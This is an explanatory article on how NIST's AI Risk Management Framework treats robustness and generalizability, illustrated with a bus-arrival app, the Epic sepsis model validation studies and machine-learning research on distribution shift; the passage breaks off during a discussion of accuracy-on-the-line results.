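# Robustness and generalizability in NIST's AI Risk Management Framework

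## What the framework is and how it defines robustness

The AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) is a voluntary guide to managing the risks of artificial intelligence, published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US Department of Commerce agency that works on measurement and technical standards. Congress called for the guide in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, and NIST released version 1.0 on January 26, 2023, after a formal request for information, three workshops and public comment on two drafts. One risk NIST describes is that a system may work in the conditions it was trained in but fail in others. NIST calls the ability to keep working in those other conditions robustness or generalizability.

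NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is for organizations of any size and in any sector that design, develop, deploy or use AI systems. NIST leaves the acceptable level of risk to each organization and any laws or sector rules that already apply to it, and leaves the choice of metrics and thresholds to human judgment. Its firmest advice is that where severe harm is already happening or catastrophic risks are present, an organization should stop development and deployment until it can manage the risk.

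The practical half of the document groups the work into four functions. Govern covers an organization's culture, policies and lines of responsibility. Map covers the context in which a system will operate and what could go wrong there, Measure covers testing for those risks and tracking them, and Manage covers deciding what to do about them. Each function is divided into categories and subcategories. One subcategory, MEASURE 2.5, concerns evidence that a system is valid and reliable and a record of the limits of its generalizability. A companion website, the Playbook, suggests actions and is also voluntary. In the introduction to the functions, which AGORA's *NIST AI Risk Management Framework* reproduces in plain text, NIST warns that the actions are not a checklist. It expects most users to begin with Govern, go on to Map, and then take up Measure or Manage.

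NIST lists seven characteristics of a trustworthy AI system: valid and reliable; safe; secure and resilient; explainable and interpretable; accountable and transparent; protective of privacy; and fair, with harmful bias managed. In NIST's diagram, "accountable and transparent" is a vertical box at the side because it relates to all the others. "Valid and reliable" is the base because NIST considers validity and reliability a necessary condition of trustworthiness, as stated in the caption. A program that ranks emergency patients by urgency may protect their records perfectly and explain every score, but nobody should rely on it if the scores are wrong. Validity and reliability are not sufficient, since NIST also considers accurate but opaque systems undesirable.

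Generalization is part of this base, so when it fails, the characteristics that depend on the base are affected too. For example, if staff audit the patient-ranking program for fairness at one hospital, the results may not apply at a second hospital with different patients and record-keeping. The audit is no more reliable a guide there than the accuracy figure that came with it.

### Training data, test data and distribution shift

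A system can pass its tests and then fail. For example, suppose developers are building an app that predicts when a city bus will reach a stop. They collect records of 100,000 trips between April and October, each with the line, hour, weather, traffic and arrival time. A learning program adjusts a model until its predictions fit nine tenths of these records, which are the training data. The remaining tenth is the held-out test data. Because the model wasn't trained on those trips, a good score on them is evidence that it has learned general patterns and has not merely memorized particular trips. Suppose the app's predictions for the held-out trips are off by two minutes on average.

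When it snows in January, buses slow down on the hills, drivers skip stops, and the app's average error grows to nine minutes, even though the app has not changed. The held-out score did not reveal this problem because the held-out trips came from the same warm months as the training trips. This is a distribution shift, a difference between the data a system was trained or tested on and the data it encounters in use. The January trips are out-of-distribution, meaning they come from conditions that the training data did not represent. Machine learning researchers also classify shifts by what has changed.

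The idea of distribution shift recurs throughout NIST's framework, although its definitions do not use the term. NIST observes that training data can change over time, "sometimes significantly and unexpectedly", and that risks measured in a laboratory may differ from those that emerge in real-world operation. It also notes that people can make the problem worse, since users may assume that AI systems work well in all settings, and a company that deploys someone else's model may not recognize that its own use carries risks the developer did not anticipate.

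### The definitions in section 3.1

In Section 3.1, "Valid and Reliable", which is less than two pages long, NIST defines four terms, taking the wording of each definition from an international standard. It warns that a system adds to risk and deserves less trust if it is inaccurate or unreliable, or generalizes poorly to "data and settings" outside its training.

The framework takes its definition of validation from ISO 9000:2015, a quality management standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Validation means confirming, by "objective evidence", that a system meets the requirements for "a specific intended use or application", so a system is always valid for a particular use. Evidence that the bus app serves passengers at a stop does not show that a depot manager can plan drivers' shifts with it.

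Reliability is the ability to perform "as required, without failure", for a given time and under given conditions. NIST says this definition comes from "the same standard" as validation but cites a different one, ISO/IEC TS 5723:2022, a joint specification of ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission. The error doesn't affect the substance. The more important phrase is "given conditions", which NIST reads as the conditions of expected use, over a period that can extend to the system's whole lifetime. Whether the bus app is unreliable in January depends on what its developers promised. If they offered it as a summer service, snow is outside the given conditions and the app has not failed under this definition.

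Accuracy, also from TS 5723, is "closeness of results" to the true values, or to values that people accept as true. NIST attaches several requests to the measurement of it:

- Measures should consider computational figures, such as the rates of false alarms and missed cases, and also how people and the system work together.
- They should demonstrate external validity, which NIST glosses as "generalizable beyond the training conditions".
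- Test sets should be realistic and represent the conditions of expected use, and the documentation should include them together with the test method.
- Results may include separate figures for different segments of the data.

Following these requests would have exposed the fault in the bus app. A test set from April to October does not represent expected use if passengers will use the app all year. Separate figures for each line might also have shown problems on the hills, even in autumn rain.

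TS 5723 also defines robustness, as a system's ability to maintain its "level of performance under a variety of circumstances". NIST widens the circumstances to include uses that nobody anticipated at first, which goes beyond anything in the paragraph on accuracy. A team cannot build a representative test set for a use it has not thought of, as it could for a condition it expects, such as winter.

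NIST says a robust system should perform as it does under expected uses and, in an unexpected setting, should also perform in ways that "minimize potential harms to people".

A system can meet either demand without meeting the other. Suppose the developers retrain the bus app and bring its average error in snow down to two minutes, the same as in summer. The app now meets the first demand, because its level of performance has held. But if its summer errors fell evenly on both sides, while in snow it nearly always shows the bus as coming later than it does, passengers who trust it will miss the last bus, and the app fails the second demand. Now suppose the developers instead leave the model alone and add a rule that when the weather service reports snow, the app stops predicting, warns passengers and shows the printed timetable. The app then fails the first demand because it makes no predictions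 in snow, but it meets the second because it strands hardly anyone.

The demands to maintain performance and to avoid harm can also conflict. In an unfamiliar setting, a system can often avoid harm by doing less, such as slowing down or passing the decision to a person, but by most measures that is a loss of performance. NIST does not say which demand should take priority in such cases, though its advice a paragraph later leans toward avoiding harm. It says that risk management should put the reduction of negative impacts first and may need to bring in a human where a system cannot detect or correct its own errors.

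The two demands also require different evidence. An organization can check the first by computing the score it already uses on data from more places and seasons. Checking the second requires judging who could get hurt and how badly, which an average error doesn't show.

NIST introduces the definition with the words "Robustness or generalizability", treating the two as one term. This causes some confusion within the section, because NIST also writes that a measure of accuracy should demonstrate generalizability, and that accuracy and robustness "can be in tension with one another". It gives no example of this tension, and much of it should disappear if a proper measure of accuracy already includes performance beyond the training conditions. The passages fit together best if accuracy, in the remark about tension, means accuracy on familiar data. A model tuned closely to summer trips, for example,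 may score better on them than a cruder model but worse in snow. Using a single term also makes the second requirement of the definition easy to miss. "Generalizability" suggests performance that carries over from one setting to another, and a reader who knows only that word would probably not guess that it includes keeping people from harm when performance does not carry over.

### Safety and resilience

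The second demand makes robustness similar to two other characteristics on NIST's list. A safe system, by the definition NIST takes from TS 5723, does not "under defined conditions" lead to a state that endangers human life, health, property or the environment. Safety covers more kinds of harm than robustness, since the robustness paragraph mentions only harm to people. But it covers fewer situations, because it applies only under conditions someone has defined, while the demand for robustness applies to unexpected settings. For example, a delivery robot could be safe on every pavement in its specification and still fail the second demand on a frozen canal.

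NIST pairs resilience with security and defines it as the ability to withstand unexpected adverse events or changes in environment or use, or to "degrade safely and gracefully" when necessary. It also describes resilience as the ability to return to normal function after such an event. NIST relates resilience to robustness and extends it to "unexpected or adversarial use", including by attackers who try to make a system fail. The clearest difference from robustness is that resilience includes recovery. A bus app that breaks down in the first snow and works again by the next morning is somewhat resilient, but it did not maintain its performance. Graceful degradation is harder to separate from robustness. The rule that falls back on the printed timetable would count as resilience under section 3.3 and as harm reduction under section 3.1. An organization that sorts its tests by characteristic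 could reasonably file the same test under either heading, or one team could assume that the other has run it.

### Stale data and data out of context

In an appendix on how AI risks differ from those of ordinary software, NIST lists data problems that can cause these risks. Training datasets "may become detached from their original and intended context", or may become "stale or outdated relative to deployment context". For example, a bus app's data become stale when the city reroutes a line, and lose their context when a second city buys the app and runs it on its own streets. NIST adds that the data may not have properly represented the intended use from the start, and that the "ground truth", the correct answers against which to check a system, may not exist or may not be available.

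According to the appendix, AI systems may also need more frequent maintenance because of "data, model, or concept drift". Data drift usually means a gradual change in the inputs, concept drift a change in the relation between inputs and correct answers, and model drift the resulting decline in performance. Ordinary software can also break when its surroundings change, but a program that applies fixed rules has no training data to go out of date. NIST cautions that pre-trained models, which developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many tasks, can increase accuracy and resilience but also raise statistical uncertainty. It finds failures of large pre-trained models harder to predict, and it lists the difficulty of "determining what to test" among the new or increased risks.

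### Revision and renaming

NIST planned from the start to keep the AI RMF current, with a formal review no later than 2028. It is already revising the framework, according to its *AI Risk Management Framework* web page. NIST has also added to the framework through profiles, which adapt it to a particular technology or sector. It released a profile for generative AI in July 2024 and a concept note for one on critical infrastructure in April 2026.

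Some of the changes come from the White House. According to a notice that now heads NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023), the White House's AI Action Plan of July 23, 2025 tasked NIST with eliminating references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. None of these topics concerns robustness or appears in section 3.1.

In a later directive, an executive order signed on September 29, 2026, President Donald Trump told the executive branch to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" as far as the law permits. *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?* (Hendrix, 2026) quotes the order's policy passage at length. NIST has begun to comply. Its general page on AI, last modified the day after the order, is now titled *Super intelligence* (2017), though the menu there still lists the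 "AI Risk Management Framework". NIST's October 22 bulletin, *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026), lists "super intelligence" with cybersecurity and privacy as a field of risk management. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reported in December that usage varies elsewhere in the government, with some agencies still writing "AI".

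The new word, "superintelligence", could mislead readers of a revised framework. As Giella notes, it typically refers to a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities, but the AI RMF covers any machine-based system that generates predictions, recommendations or decisions for a given set of objectives, including the bus app.

NIST does not appear to have published a revised text by early December 2026. Its *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), the web copy of the chapter containing section 3.1, has a notice that a new version is in progress but keeps the original definitions.

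## NIST's view: document a system's limits and monitor it in use

NIST's practical advice assumes that no AI system works everywhere. *Measure*, the part of NIST's Playbook on testing and tracking risks, calls current AI systems "brittle" and warns that they "do not transfer well outside of the training environment". The warning appears under MEASURE 1.3, an outcome about involving assessors who did not build the system, where NIST concludes that organizations will have to evaluate systems locally and monitor them continuously. NIST plans to update the Playbook once it has revised the framework.

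The main argument for this approach is that an organization can use it without solving the problem of generalization. The bus app's switch to the printed timetable, for example, helps even if nobody knows how to build an app that works in snow. A weakness that staff know about is also usually less dangerous than one they discover through an accident.

NIST's *Outline* (2025), a plan for a standard on AI testing, gives a further reason. Developers understand their model but are unlikely to know how resellers and end users will apply it. End users know their own setting but lack the developer's technical insight, so a developer's test results cannot replace testing where the model is used. Nobody has the time or money to test every combination of circumstances, but an organization can concentrate on the conditions it expects and those just beyond them. NIST also suggests looking beyond average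 scores for "pockets of failures" that could be costly, such as failures on a single hilly bus line.

### From realistic testing to safe failure

NIST turns this advice into concrete actions under MEASURE 2.3 to 2.6. The numbering is not a strict order. For example, a team has to define a system's operating conditions, which comes under 2.5, before it can run the realistic tests in 2.3.

Under MEASURE 2.3, teams show that a system performs well in conditions similar to its deployment setting. NIST's reason is that tests on stored data can only approximate real use. NIST suggests testing in "non-optimized conditions" and measuring the rates of false alarms and missed cases against correct answers from the deployment setting. Teams should also write down how the test setting differs from the real one. For the bus app, this would mean testing with the late and incomplete weather reports the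 live app will receive, and recording that no test took place in winter.

Under MEASURE 2.4, the organization monitors the system after release. NIST suggests comparing live performance with results from before deployment, and using statistical tests or expert judgment to see whether new inputs or outputs differ from those seen in testing. Automatic alerts should flag such differences, and staff should review unexpected data and warn users when outputs may be unreliable. Comparing inputs can reveal a change immediately, because snow shows up in the weather data before any bus is late. Checking accuracy takes longer, because the organization needs to know the correct answers. The bus app gets them within minutes, but a hospital may wait days for a diagnosis.

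For MEASURE 2.5, the outcome on validity and the limits of generalizability, NIST asks teams to check external validity, as in section 3.1, and two other kinds:

- Construct validity means that a test measures the concept it claims to measure. This matters when developers use a stand-in for something they cannot observe directly, such as a person's "hireability".
- Internal validity means that other variables do not explain the relationship under test.

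Teams should also report how much results vary, for instance with confidence intervals, and test the system in scenarios that differ from the operational environment. They then decide what happens when the system leaves its valid range. Options include alerting users and asking a person to review the output. NIST also recommends logging each attempt to use the system outside that range and modifying the system over time to extend the range. If the log were full of January requests, the bus app's developers would know which extension their passengers need most.

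MEASURE 2.6 covers safety, including whether a system can fail safely "if made to operate beyond its knowledge limits". NIST suggests stress-testing the system under likely problems, such as drift or heavy load, and beyond its known limits. Teams should recreate the conditions of past incidents and near misses. They can also use chaos engineering, which means deliberately disrupting parts of a system to see how the rest responds. The bus app's developers could cut off the weather feed and check that the timetable still appears. NIST also asks teams to record the conditions in which the system has failed safely, rehearse their response to incidents, and measure how long that response takes.

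### The Epic sepsis model

A model for predicting sepsis shows what kind of problem these steps can catch. Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages organs, and early treatment can save lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells hospital records software, released a model that scores each patient's risk every 15 minutes and can alert staff. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Epic had developed and validated it on data from 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. All of this happened before NIST published the AI RMF.

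Epic reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with the condition than to one without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUC of 1.

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the model on the records of 27,697 patients at Michigan Medicine, who had 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays (7%). The model's AUC was 0.63. With alerts set at a score of 6 or higher, it missed 1,709 patients with sepsis (67%), although it raised alerts for 18% of all hospitalized patients. It caught only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics, the patients an alert could have helped most.

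Epic replied that a higher alert threshold would reduce false positives and suit attending physicians and nurses. But the model would also miss more cases at a higher threshold, and the change could not raise the AUC, which takes all possible thresholds into account.

Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, blames the gap on how Epic defined sepsis. Singh explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic counted cases hospitals had billed as sepsis, and that billing practices differ between hospitals. Epic also dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model can do well by this standard by flagging patients whom doctors are already treating. Singh considers the definition imprecise and not clinically meaningful, though he does not call Epic's analysis wrong.

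Distribution shift also played a part. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a later study of nine hospitals and more than 800,000 encounters, in which the model did worse where sepsis was more common. Its AUC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72 across the nine hospitals, according to figures in Patel, Crusco and colleagues' *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (2026). Epic's definition of sepsis cannot easily explain such a wide spread within one study. Most likely, weak validation made the model look better than it was, and differences between hospitals then made its performance uneven. The studies do not show how much of the gap at Michigan came from each.

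The check on construct validity in MEASURE 2.5 would have exposed the problem earliest. Before selling the model, Epic could have asked whether billing codes and treatment times measured sepsis or only the hospital's response to it. A hospital that bought the model could have found the missed cases through MEASURE 2.3, by running the model for a few months without showing clinicians its alerts and comparing its scores with a clinical definition of sepsis. Monitoring under MEASURE 2.4 might not have helped, because if a hospital had judged the model against the same billing codes, the results could have looked as good as Epic's.

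Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. It trained this version on Sepsis-3, a clinical definition of sepsis (*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*), and let hospitals adjust the model with their own data. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) compared both versions over 227,091 encounters in four health systems, and the second version did better at every site (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*).

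| Version | Who measured it | Where | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Epic | Three sites | 0.76–0.83 |
| 1 | Wong, Otles and colleagues | Michigan Medicine | 0.63 |
| 1 | Wong, Currey and colleagues | Four health systems | 0.65–0.84 |
| 2 | Epic | Three sites | 0.83–0.86 |
| 2 | Wong, Currey and colleagues | Four health systems | 0.82–0.92 |

The second version still has limits. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one hospital system had to set the alert threshold at 14 and another at 37. At those settings, only 13% to 26% of patients with alerts had sepsis. Epic also advises hospitals not to rely on scores from a patient's first hour if no complete blood count is available. MEASURE 2.5 calls for documenting limits like this, but this one left 9.8% to 30.1% of sepsis cases outside the evaluation, depending on the site, so a hospital needs another way to find those patients.

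Part of the old measurement problem also remains, because the study's Sepsis-3 definition counted only patients who eventually received antibiotics and had a body fluid culture. Cases that doctors never treated were therefore missing from the results. All four health systems had adjusted the model to their own patients, so the researchers could not say how well it works without that step. They recommend that every hospital validate it locally. According to Epic, 95 health care organizations were using the second version in August 2025, and more than 100 were still using the first.

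### Generative AI and NIST's newer evaluation work

The sepsis model has one task, but people can ask a chatbot almost anything, which makes its operating conditions much harder to define. NIST addressed such systems in its Generative AI Profile (NIST AI 600-1). According to *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026), the profile covers twelve risks and suggests more than 200 actions.

For MEASURE 2.5, the profile also warns against judging a system's abilities from narrow or anecdotal tests. NIST suggests checking the sources a system cites and the origin of its training and test data. Organizations should document how far human expertise has improved the system's performance, for example through fine-tuning. They should also review safeguards regularly, especially when the system operates in new circumstances, and revisit the reasons they first judged it safe to deploy. This review is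 the most relevant to generalization, because those reasons may depend on conditions that no longer hold.

NIST's *New Report*, a summary of its February 2026 publication AI 800-3, distinguishes two measures that evaluators often confuse. Benchmark accuracy is a model's performance on the questions in a test, while generalized accuracy is its expected performance on the larger population of similar questions. An estimate of generalized accuracy is less certain because a different sample of questions might have produced a different score.

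NIST recommends a statistical method, the generalized linear mixed model, that estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each AI model. It tested the method on results from 22 large language models and three benchmarks. Some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, so a buyer could not be confident that the higher-scoring model would also do better on new questions. The method also detects inconsistency that average scores don't show. A group of models scored about 83% on both a simple table task and a logical argument task, but their answers to the same question varied more between attempts on the logic task.

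Generalized accuracy still covers only questions like those in the benchmark. In the bus example, it would help developers estimate the app's error on all trips between April and October from a sample of them, but not its error on trips in January.

The AI Technology Evaluation, which NIST launched in July 2026, addresses a different weakness of benchmarks. If test questions have leaked into a model's training data, a high score may reflect memorization. NIST (2026) therefore keeps the test data secret and runs the models that developers volunteer. The program began with three tests, on quantum dots, genomics data and video events, and results from one model. NIST hopes to expand it to hundreds of tasks and datasets. Even a secret test can fail to match the conditions in which a model will be used. In its *FAQs*, NIST cautions users not to expect similar results on new data and tasks, and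 says that some generalization might become possible once the program includes many more datasets and tasks.

### Voluntary guidance without a threshold

The main objection to NIST's approach is that an organization can follow it and still deploy a system that performs badly. Under MEASURE 2.3, NIST suggests that organizations document how much "distributional shift or model drift from baseline performance is acceptable", but it gives no figure. A hospital could decide that missing two thirds of sepsis cases is acceptable, and critics would have no NIST threshold to cite in response.

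*Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) argues for a stricter system for advanced AI that could endanger society as a whole. Regulators would set risk limits, and developers would have to show that they stay below them. The proposal is modeled on nuclear safety, where a reactor's designers must show that they expect core damage less than once in 10,000 years. The paper suggests an illustrative limit of 1 in 100,000 for the risk that AI-enabled biological weapons create a major threat to global security.

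NIST sets no such limits because the right ones depend on context. In the *Outline*, NIST writes that AI systems are so complex and varied that its proposed testing standard "can only provide a framework and toolkit", and that the field is changing too quickly for technical requirements. It took the same approach in August 2026 with a draft called the TEVV-Athlon Framework. According to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), the draft helps organizations build their own evaluations instead of relying on "one-size-fits-all tests".

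The sepsis results partly support NIST's view. A single national alert threshold would have been a mistake, since hospitals needed scores as different as 14 and 37 to catch the same share of cases. But a regulator could require every hospital to catch at least 60% of cases and let each one choose its own threshold. Differences in context are therefore a better reason to avoid uniform settings than to avoid minimum performance requirements for a particular use.

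The stricter proposal is also hard to put into practice, because a limit on risk only works if someone can measure the risk. In the *Outline*, NIST warns that evaluators cannot assess some characteristics of AI systems as rigorously as high-assurance work requires. NIST is still developing methods for assessing robustness "across more wide-ranging contexts", according to its report on ARIA 0.1, a pilot evaluation. Wasil and colleagues also acknowledge that regulators will need new kinds of technical evidence.

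The framework is voluntary and offers no certification, but Dhiman reports that it is increasingly treated as an expected baseline by US agencies and in procurement. Colorado's original AI law let companies cite the framework in their legal defense, but the state repealed and replaced that law in 2026.

Voluntary guidance also makes it easy for each party to leave the testing to another. Wong, Currey and colleagues note that health systems commonly adopt sepsis tools without validating them internally. NIST has recognized a similar problem in the response to AI failures, and its *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists clearer responsibilities for developers, deployers and users as an area for future work.

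No study seems to have measured whether organizations that follow the AI RMF have fewer failures. The sepsis studies support local validation, but they tested a product rather than the framework. A fair comparison would be hard because organizations that adopt the framework may already be more careful than others. They may also report more failures because they monitor their systems more closely.

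## The view from machine learning research: robustness depends on which changes are meant

Researchers who study distribution shift consider the word "robust" incomplete until someone names the changes a system must withstand. The bus app could stay accurate through a wet autumn but lose accuracy when the city opens a new bus lane. To state the change exactly, researchers write P for the distribution of the system's training data and Q for the distribution of the data it receives in use. Each covers the inputs x (the line, hour, weather and traffic) and the correct answers, or labels, y (the arrival times).

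Three kinds of difference between P and Q have standard names:

- Covariate shift changes how often each input occurs, P(x), but not the relation between inputs and answers, P(y | x). A wet autumn brings more rainy trips, but rain delays a bus as much as before.
- Label shift changes how often each answer occurs, P(y), but not what the inputs look like for a given answer, P(x | y). A disease becomes rarer, but the patients who have it show the same symptoms.
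- Concept shift changes P(y | x) itself. After the bus lane opens, the same line at the same hour in the same weather arrives earlier.

The remedy depends on the kind of shift. Under covariate shift, developers can weight each training example by Q(x)/P(x), so that rainy trips count more. This fails for snow, where P(x) is zero and there are no trips to weight. It also fails for the bus lane, because the old arrival times are now wrong and developers need new labels.

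### One detector at two prevalences

Whether a system has maintained its performance can also depend on the metric. Suppose a detector for a disease has 90% sensitivity, meaning it flags 90% of patients who have the disease, and 90% specificity, meaning it correctly clears 90% of patients who don't. A hospital where 20% of patients have the disease adopts it, and then a clinic where only 2% do. This is a pure label shift, so sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

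| Per 1,000 patients | 20% prevalence | 2% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 200 | 20 |
| Correct alerts | 180 | 18 |
| False alerts | 80 | 98 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Share of alerts that are correct | 69% | 16% |

The detector is right about 900 of 1,000 patients in both places, so measured by accuracy, it has maintained its performance. A nurse at the clinic would disagree, because five of every six alerts there are false. NIST leaves the choice of metric to the organization, so its definition of robustness could support either conclusion.

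The AUC stays the same under pure label shift, because it does not depend on how many patients have the disease. The sepsis model's AUC varied widely across nine hospitals, so those hospitals probably differed in more than prevalence.

### Worst-case error over a stated set

Researchers often define robustness through the worst case. They choose a set S of distributions that the system should handle and measure the model f by its highest error on any of them:

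R(f) = max over Q in S of error(f, Q)

A lower R(f) means a more robust model, but the number depends heavily on S. If S contains only P, R(f) is the ordinary test error. If S contains every possible distribution, it includes one where all the model's answers are wrong, so every model scores 100% error. Useful sets lie between these extremes. *On the Limitations of General Purpose Domain Generalisation Methods* (2022) describes earlier theoretical work in which S contains only mixtures of a fixed list of domains, such as particular hospitals. The error on a mixture is a weighted average of the errors on its parts, so it cannot exceed the worst of them. If an organization tests a model at eight hospitals, the highest error it finds is therefore an upper limit for any mix of their patients, but not for patients at a ninth hospital.

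A system's average accuracy can hide how badly it does in its weakest domain. *Where Detectors Fail* (2026) compared systems that detect fake news on Chinese social media. One averaged 88.65% but scored 97.37% on military stories and 75.00% on science. Two others had nearly the same average accuracy, 91.58% and 91.63%, but scored 86.96% and 89.66% respectively in their weakest domains.

Naming the set can also help developers train a better model. Many failures come from spurious correlations, patterns that hold in the training data but not elsewhere. In an example from Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*, a model trained on images of cows mostly on grass and camels mostly on sand learns to call any animal on grass a cow. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) trained models against a range of plausible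 target distributions. This improved accuracy in the new setting over standard training by 38.9% on a test with misleading backgrounds behind birds, and by 49.5% on a test with photographs of celebrities. Older methods that only make the inputs from different settings look alike did poorly, since they can match the backgrounds.

NIST's phrase "a variety of circumstances" does not specify which distributions a model must handle, and its mention of unanticipated uses adds distributions that nobody can list. Some researchers share NIST's view that such choices depend on context. Alexander D'Amour and colleagues, quoted by Datanami (2020), write that what a medical model must generalize across depends on "the details of the deployment", and they prefer tests built around those requirements to standard benchmarks. Each organization therefore has to state its own set of distributions. If a record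 under MEASURE 2.5 calls a model "robust" but does not name the changes, the metric and the acceptable loss, an auditor cannot check the claim.

### Robustness without generalization

The philosophers Timo Freiesleben and Thomas Grote object to treating robustness and generalization as one concept. In *Beyond Generalization* (2023), they define robustness as the relative stability of a "robustness target" under specific interventions on a "modifier". The target might be a model's accuracy, a single prediction or the explanation a system gives, and the modifier might be the camera or the patient population. Generalization concerns how well a model performs on new data, not how much a target changes when the modifier does.

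A model can have stable performance without low worst-case error, or the reverse. Suppose model A is 95% accurate in summer and 85% accurate in winter, while model B is 80% accurate in both. B is more stable, but A is more accurate in both seasons. B is more robust if we read NIST's definition literally, since it is better able to "maintain its level of performance", whereas A is more robust if we judge by worst-case error.

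NIST also requires accuracy, so in practice a stable but poor model would not count as valid and reliable. The distinction still matters for documentation, because an organization that reports only the drop between settings makes B look better, while one that reports only the lowest score leaves out A's ten-point fall, which might be the earliest sign of a problem.

### Whether anyone can know the limits before deployment

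Machine learning theory gives a reason to doubt that organizations can fully document a system's limits before deployment. Shai Ben-David and colleagues proved the best-known result in *A Theory of Learning from Different Domains* (2010). For a model h from a family H of possible models, with yes-or-no answers, it states:

error(h, Q) ≤ error(h, P) + ½ d(P, Q) + λ

Developers can estimate the error on P from held-out test data. The distance d(P, Q) reflects how much the rate of disagreement between two models from H can differ between inputs from P and inputs from Q. Developers can estimate it with unlabeled inputs from the new setting. The last term, λ, is the lowest combined error on P and Q that any single model in H can achieve. It is small if one model could serve both settings well, and estimating it requires labels from Q.

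An extreme case shows why λ matters. Suppose two settings have identical inputs, but every correct answer in the second is the opposite of the answer in the first. A model with no errors on P has a test error of 0, and the distance is also 0, so an organization that looked only at these measurable terms would predict no errors in the second setting. But any model that is right in one setting is wrong in the other, so λ is 1 and the bound permits an error of 100%.

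Advance documentation can still be useful despite the theorem. If engineers have good reason to think the relation between inputs and answers is the same in both places, they can assume λ is small and write that assumption down. The bound is also an upper limit, so the actual error may be much lower.

A further difficulty is that training can be underspecified, meaning that it can produce many models that score equally well on held-out data but behave differently in new conditions. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour et al., 2020) illustrates this with a simple epidemic model. Early on, infections grow at a rate equal to the transmission rate minus the recovery rate. Transmission and recovery rates of 0.4 and 0.2 per day therefore fit the first weeks as well as rates of 0.3 and 0.1, since both give growth of 0.2. But about 15% of the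 population is infected at the peak with the first pair of rates, and about 30% with the second. More early data of the same kind would hardly help to choose between them.

The researchers then looked for the same effect in real systems. They repeatedly trained models in nearly identical ways, often varying only the random seed, which sets details such as a model's starting values, and put the results through stress tests:

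- They trained 50 image classifiers of the same design, ResNet-50. Accuracy on the standard test averaged about 76%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated images it averaged about 20%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points.
- Ten models for detecting eye disease performed similarly on familiar cameras but varied more on a type of camera absent from the training data.
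- A set of 1,000 genomic predictors gave more varied results on people whose ancestry differed from that of the training group.
- One hundred predictors built on the language model BERT differed in how strongly they relied on gender stereotypes.

These results mean that the limits recorded for one trained model may not apply to the next version. If developers retrain the bus app's model with a new seed and get the same held-out score, the model may still behave differently in snow, so they need to repeat the stress tests.

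Stress tests reveal such differences only if someone has thought of the relevant change. D'Amour and colleagues call good coverage of possible failures "a major challenge", as quoted in Discover Magazine's *Google Reveals Major Hidden Weakness In Machine Learning*. Tests can also mislead when they include very few examples of a rare condition. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) tested methods for correcting models that rely on misleading patterns. In most of its datasets, the validation data had only two examples from each minority group. Because a model can classify two examples correctly by chance, validation scores significantly overestimated final test performance and sometimes led to the wrong choice of settings.

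NIST partly anticipated these problems. In the Playbook, it asks organizations to document risks that they will not or cannot measure. The framework also relies on monitoring after release, which can supply the missing labels from Q.

In some settings, though, the labels never arrive. A bank that refuses a loan doesn't find out whether the applicant would have repaid it. A hospital can ask clinicians to review a random sample of records, but this is expensive when the disease is rare. At 2% prevalence, clinicians reviewing 1,000 records would find about 20 patients with the disease, and an estimate of 90% sensitivity from 20 patients has a margin of error of roughly 13 percentage points.

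Researchers have tried to estimate a model's accuracy on new inputs without labels. The method in *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) uses how often different models agree on those inputs. But *ODP-Bench* (2025), which compared methods of this kind, found that they failed when groups in the data differed by a strong spurious correlation and worked much better on groups without one. A hospital that relied on such an estimate could therefore miss failures caused by a model's shortcuts, which ordinary test scores also tend to miss.

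Monitoring addresses the theoretical problem well when labels arrive quickly and early mistakes are tolerable. Otherwise, an organization has to rely on assumptions about the new setting, and it should record them as assumptions.

### Whether accuracy and robustness conflict

Researchers can test NIST's remark that accuracy and robustness "can be in tension" by checking whether models that do better on P do worse on Q.

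Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, mostly found the opposite. They trained more than 3,000 models of many designs and plotted each model's accuracy on familiar data against its accuracy on shifted data, using a probit scale, which stretches differences near 0% and 100%. The points usually fell close to a rising straight line. For 219 models trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, the line explained 99.6% of the variation in accuracy on a newly collected version of the test set. For 162 models that classified satellite images, it explained 98.4%, even though the new images came from later years and the researchers counted only accuracy in the worst-performing region.

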